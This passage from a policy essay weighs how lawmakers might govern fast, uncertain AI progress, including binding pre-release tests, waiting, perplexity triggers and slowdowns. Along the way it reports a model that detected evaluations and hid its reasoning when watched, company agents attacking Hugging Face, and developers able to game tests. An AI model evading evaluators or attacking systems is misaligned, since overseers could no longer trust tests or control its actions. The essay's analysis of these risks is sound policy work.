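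A legislator could reasonably use this survey's forecasts as evidence that experts now take AGI more seriously. The exact dates depend too much on how the questions were worded to be used for setting when a law takes effect.

### Underestimating exponential growth

Frazier and colleagues attribute people's failure to anticipate AI progress to linear intuition. Psychologists have studied this bias for half a century. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the first few values of a growing series and asked them to estimate a later one by intuition.

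In one example, an index of pollution rises over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so after another five years the index would be around 22,000. In tasks like this, two-thirds of participants often gave less than a tenth of the correct answer. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help, and people with everyday experience of growth processes did no better.

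Studies of instruction during the COVID-19 pandemic had more encouraging results. For *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020), Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast surveyed Americans in late March 2020, when cases were rising exponentially. Participants described the rise as closer to a straight line than it was. In two further experiments, the researchers told some participants about this bias and asked them to avoid it. Those participants perceived faster growth and supported social distancing more.

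Presentation also affects how well people understand exponential growth. In *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases*, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele (2020) asked people how many infections a country would avoid by slowing the spread of a disease. Most people drastically underestimated the benefit. They did better when the researchers described the spread by its doubling time instead of its daily growth rate. When the researchers asked how much time the country would gain, the median answer was correct.

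METR already reports its trend as a doubling time, which may be easier for officials to understand. Officials can also use a calculator, unlike the participants in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments, who answered by intuition. The bias is therefore most likely to matter when a politician hears about AI progress in a conversation or a headline and doesn't work out what the trend implies.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether lawmakers and regulators who deal with AI underestimate its growth in this way. They may well do so, since the bias is common and familiarity with growth did not remove it in 1975. But the bias does not explain the experts' error on time horizons, because the experts appear to have extended the known trend fairly well.

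## Proposals for governing AI when its pace is uncertain

Experts who extended the known trend still underestimated the models of early 2026, so anyone drafting AI rules has to allow for bad forecasts. People who agree that AI outpaces legislatures disagree about how to respond, and Kevin Frazier has argued for opposite responses. In December 2024, he and two colleagues wrote that o3's puzzle score meant regulators had to act immediately. Nine months later, *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) started from the same premise but concluded that doing nothing might be lawmakers' best option.

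A good proposal should work whether AI improves at a steady exponential rate or suddenly jumps. The main danger of steady progress is that rules go out of date, while a jump may give officials no warning.

### Binding tests before release

In June 2026, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block a release only because of these four risks, with protections against political favoritism. Developers would also have to protect their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

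Requiring developers to test every model above a certain size works fairly well when growth is steady, because nobody has to forecast when such a model will be finished. But the tests become too easy as models improve. Suppose the hardest task in a test takes people eight times as long as the tasks that today's best model can manage. Models would reach that level after three doublings in the length of task they can manage, which would take a year if the length doubles every four months and 21 months if it doubles every seven.

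Hard enough tests would detect a jump in one of the four areas before release, but they might miss a jump in some other dangerous skill. Amodei admits that fixed lists of requirements miss some of the biggest risks.

Controlling releases also does not prevent accidents inside a company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a power to block releases would not have prevented the attack. By November, Amodei had widened his proposal. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block either.

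Tests can also be inconclusive. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Amodei's June essay is ambiguous about what should happen when a safety test is inconclusive. In one passage he would block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. In his list of elements, however, the government can act if a model "is determined" to present unacceptable risks, which an inconclusive test would not establish. A legislature would have to choose between these standards, and the choice will matter in more cases as models get better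 at recognizing tests.

Other critics worry about who would control the regime. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, who calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He expects the leading companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out everyone else. Amodei's exemption for smaller developers would reduce this problem, but the rules would still burden any challenger about to reach the frontier.

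In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry police itself, which supports binding tests by outsiders, provided they are independent of the industry. Bullock's worry about lenient auditors in Illinois applies to these tests too.

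Developers can also meet a regulator's requirements only on paper. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate one of its own. He supports mandatory risk reports but thinks a company such as xAI or Meta could easily game them if it wanted to.

### The case for waiting

Dickinson and Frazier think lawmakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting too soon than by waiting too long, mainly because statutes are "sticky". Companies reorganize around a new law, some businesses come to depend on it, and it survives even if it works badly. Bad rules in a large market can also spread to other places. California's rule on flammable furniture became a national standard in practice, and potentially toxic flame retardants spread with it.

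They also warn against duties that a government cannot check. Federal agencies spend between $250,000 and $2 million on an average environmental impact statement, but federal auditors found little information about the costs and benefits of these reviews.

If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier recommend laws with provisions that account for uncertainty. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. A sunrise clause delays the law's start until a condition is met, such as an agency having enough staff to enforce it. Legislators can also schedule a review of whether the law reduced the harm it targeted.

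A sunset clause limits how long a bad rule lasts, but three years is a long time at the current rate of AI progress. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold in that time. A rule made outdated by a jump in capabilities in the first month could stay in force for almost the full three years. A sunrise clause can fail because the legislature that sets the condition often controls the budget needed to meet it. Congress has given CAISI $10 million a year, so a law that waited until CAISI was ready might never take effect.

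The evidence for restraint is also one-sided. Dickinson and Frazier describe several rules that did harm or wasted money, but they do not compare them with cases in which governments waited too long. One of their examples, the elevator, was heavily regulated and still became widespread.

Waiting also works only if the first harms are small enough to learn from. That is plausible if AI improves steadily, since weak attacks should come before strong ones. The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage, and companies and officials learned a great deal from it. But after a sudden jump in capabilities, the first serious incident could be very large.

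Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) argues that only some of the accidents people fear ever happen, so society needs flexible ways to deal with those that do. The post likens regulation to a real option, the right to invest later instead of now. Such an option is valuable when the investment is hard to undo and better information is coming. But the same reasoning favors acting early if the harm cannot be undone.

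In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan argue that the US government should take "low-regret" steps now, which would have few downsides if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, so that it can slow automated AI research later if necessary. Leicht's plan to build up regulators' expertise is one such step.

### Laws that wait for a trigger

Legislators could also pass a law now that takes effect only when something measurable happens. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany suggests that rising job losses could trigger extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich, while job growth could trigger better sick leave. Other rules could tighten gradually as models improve. AI companies have already voluntarily pledged particular safeguards if their models gain particular abilities. Skladany considers these pledges insufficient because they carry no penalties, do not bind every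 company, and let each company decide what is safe enough.

The hard part is choosing what to measure. A recession could trigger the job-loss provisions even if AI played no part in it. Extra benefits would still help people, but a special tax on AI companies would make little sense.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that could serve as a trigger for models themselves. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they are better at monitoring AI. Perplexity describes how badly a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the same loss that scaling laws predict:

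log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

n is the number of tokens in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token before seeing it. The figures below come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The middle column converts them into a typical (geometric mean) probability, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
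|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open math problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative" abilities, expected but not yet seen |

Pachocki does not know what the next abilities would be, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the last range is an extrapolation and not his proposed ceiling. But suppose Congress turned the idea into a law with these terms:

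- **Trigger:** a model's log-perplexity falls below 0.72.
- **Measurer:** CAISI runs the test.
- **Consequence:** the developer may not release the model or use it for research until CAISI confirms that the developer can monitor it reliably.

If CAISI adopted OpenAI's test unchanged, the law could restrict OpenAI's model and leave a more capable rival alone. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal code, which other companies' models were not trained on. If this unfamiliarity added 0.06 to a rival's score, the rival's model would reach 0.72 only when it was as capable as an OpenAI model at 0.66, which is already past the range where Pachocki expects new abilities.

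The trigger could also go off falsely if a developer had trained its model on text very similar to the test. A developer trying to avoid the trigger could make its model slightly less confident in every prediction, which would raise its perplexity without changing which answers it ranked as most likely. CAISI would therefore need access to the model itself, and it would need to keep its test material secret, draw it from many fields and replace it regularly.

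A more serious problem is that perplexity misses some real gains. Pachocki concedes that reasoning at length makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. A law based on perplexity alone would probably have missed the jump that came with o3.

A perplexity limit is better suited to steady growth. Developers can forecast loss quite accurately before training, so they could tell CAISI months ahead that a planned model was likely to cross the limit. Adding other triggers, such as success on AISI's simulated networks, would catch more jumps but cause more false alarms. False alarms would do less damage if crossing a limit led first to closer testing, and to a ban only if the tests went badly. The EU similarly treats training compute as creating a presumption that a developer can contest.

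### Slowing AI down

Governments could also gain time if AI advanced more slowly. Amodei called for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That timing is his guess and does not come from a measured trend.

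Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He now believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three parts. Developers would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working on site. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian countries.

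The other measures depend on the evaluators, since a company has little reason to slow down unless it can check that its competitors are doing the same. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators full access, but Mowshowitz finds that neither has provided it, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators also cannot always publish what they learn, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of its evidence.

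*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) added a proposal for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

By a rough calculation, such a wait might slow growth in the length of tasks AI can manage from eightfold a year to about three- or fourfold. This assumes that each new model doubles task length and takes four months to develop, and that the full wait delays the next model, stretching each cycle to six or seven months. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working in the meantime.

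A 60-day minimum wait could matter more in an intelligence explosion, whose most extreme form requires ever-shorter feedback loops, because it would allow only about six loops a year. Capabilities could still jump, since the wait does not limit how much a single loop can add, but researchers would have at least two months to study each new model before it helped to build another. Regulators would also need a definition of "much more capable" that a company could not avoid by splitting one large advance into several small ones.

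Companies have already slowed down voluntarily. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which the company says hurt it competitively. Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month doubling time.

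Other developers did not stop. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and November 18. 80,000 Hours argues that nobody wants to slow down first because every week of delay gives competitors a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. It adds that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

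A law could bind every American company, but not Chinese ones. Amodei says US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, less than the extra year or two he hopes to gain. His plan therefore depends on an agreement with China or a longer US lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tighter controls on chips and better protection against model theft, which would both help preserve that lead.

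In September, Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but this falls far short of a shared limit on progress. Some critics want him to go further. Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by repeating his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

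### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that institutions are running out of time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the even slower process of getting organizations to adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy at a similar pace. They favor policies that make society more resilient over those that restrict who can develop AI.

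Early adoption looks much faster than that. Long's *AI v. the Law* cites a Stanford report in which the share of respondents using generative AI in at least one business function rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024. But a company where one team drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its whole business around AI. The figures show that companies were quick to try AI, though the way most people work may still be changing slowly.

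Some harms do not depend on wide adoption. An attacker could have found the PHP flaw that a researcher discovered with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hugging Face attack came from agents inside a single company. AI developers also adopt their own products unusually quickly, so AI could speed up AI research long before it changes most offices.

Slow adoption can make cyberattacks more dangerous, because thousands of organizations have to install each fix. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for employment and education, where harm usually requires many people to change what they do. Their advice on resilience is useful in both cases, since an organization that installs fixes quickly is safer however fast AI improves.

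### General duties and liability

Some legal scholars object that law does not need to match technology step by step. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, observes that only some new technologies cause legal problems, and that these problems differ in kind. A technology may need a new rule, make it unclear how an existing rule applies, cause a rule to cover too much or too little, or leave a rule without a purpose. The time between an invention and a statute is therefore a poor measure of whether the law has failed. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, goes further and claims that law is often far ahead of technology.

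*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the best tools for governing new technology are existing general common-law rules, which judges develop case by case. Dickinson and Frazier give the example of defamation, where a company can be liable for culpably publishing a false and damaging statement whether a person or a language model wrote it. Similarly, a duty to take reasonable care applies to next year's model without amendment, and courts can expect more care as the dangers become better known. Such general duties handle steady growth better than a statute with a fixed number in it.

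Liability and criminal law are less reliable after a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Victims also have to show who was responsible, which is difficult if an attacker used a model that anyone can download. Computer-crime laws often require intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when AI agents choose a target that nobody gave them.

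Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, wants both safety regulation and liability law. Companies that complied with every safety regulation would still be liable if they failed to take reasonable care. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability alone is not enough, because a company's financial incentives do not fully match the public's interest in safety.

General duties also need someone to enforce them. Long describes the pacing problem partly as a shortage of enforcement capacity. He writes that courts once had to deal with a phone spammer in Kansas, whereas today's spammers are online and often hard to identify. If he is right, legislators worried about AI-assisted fraud would achieve more by paying for investigators than by passing another law against it.
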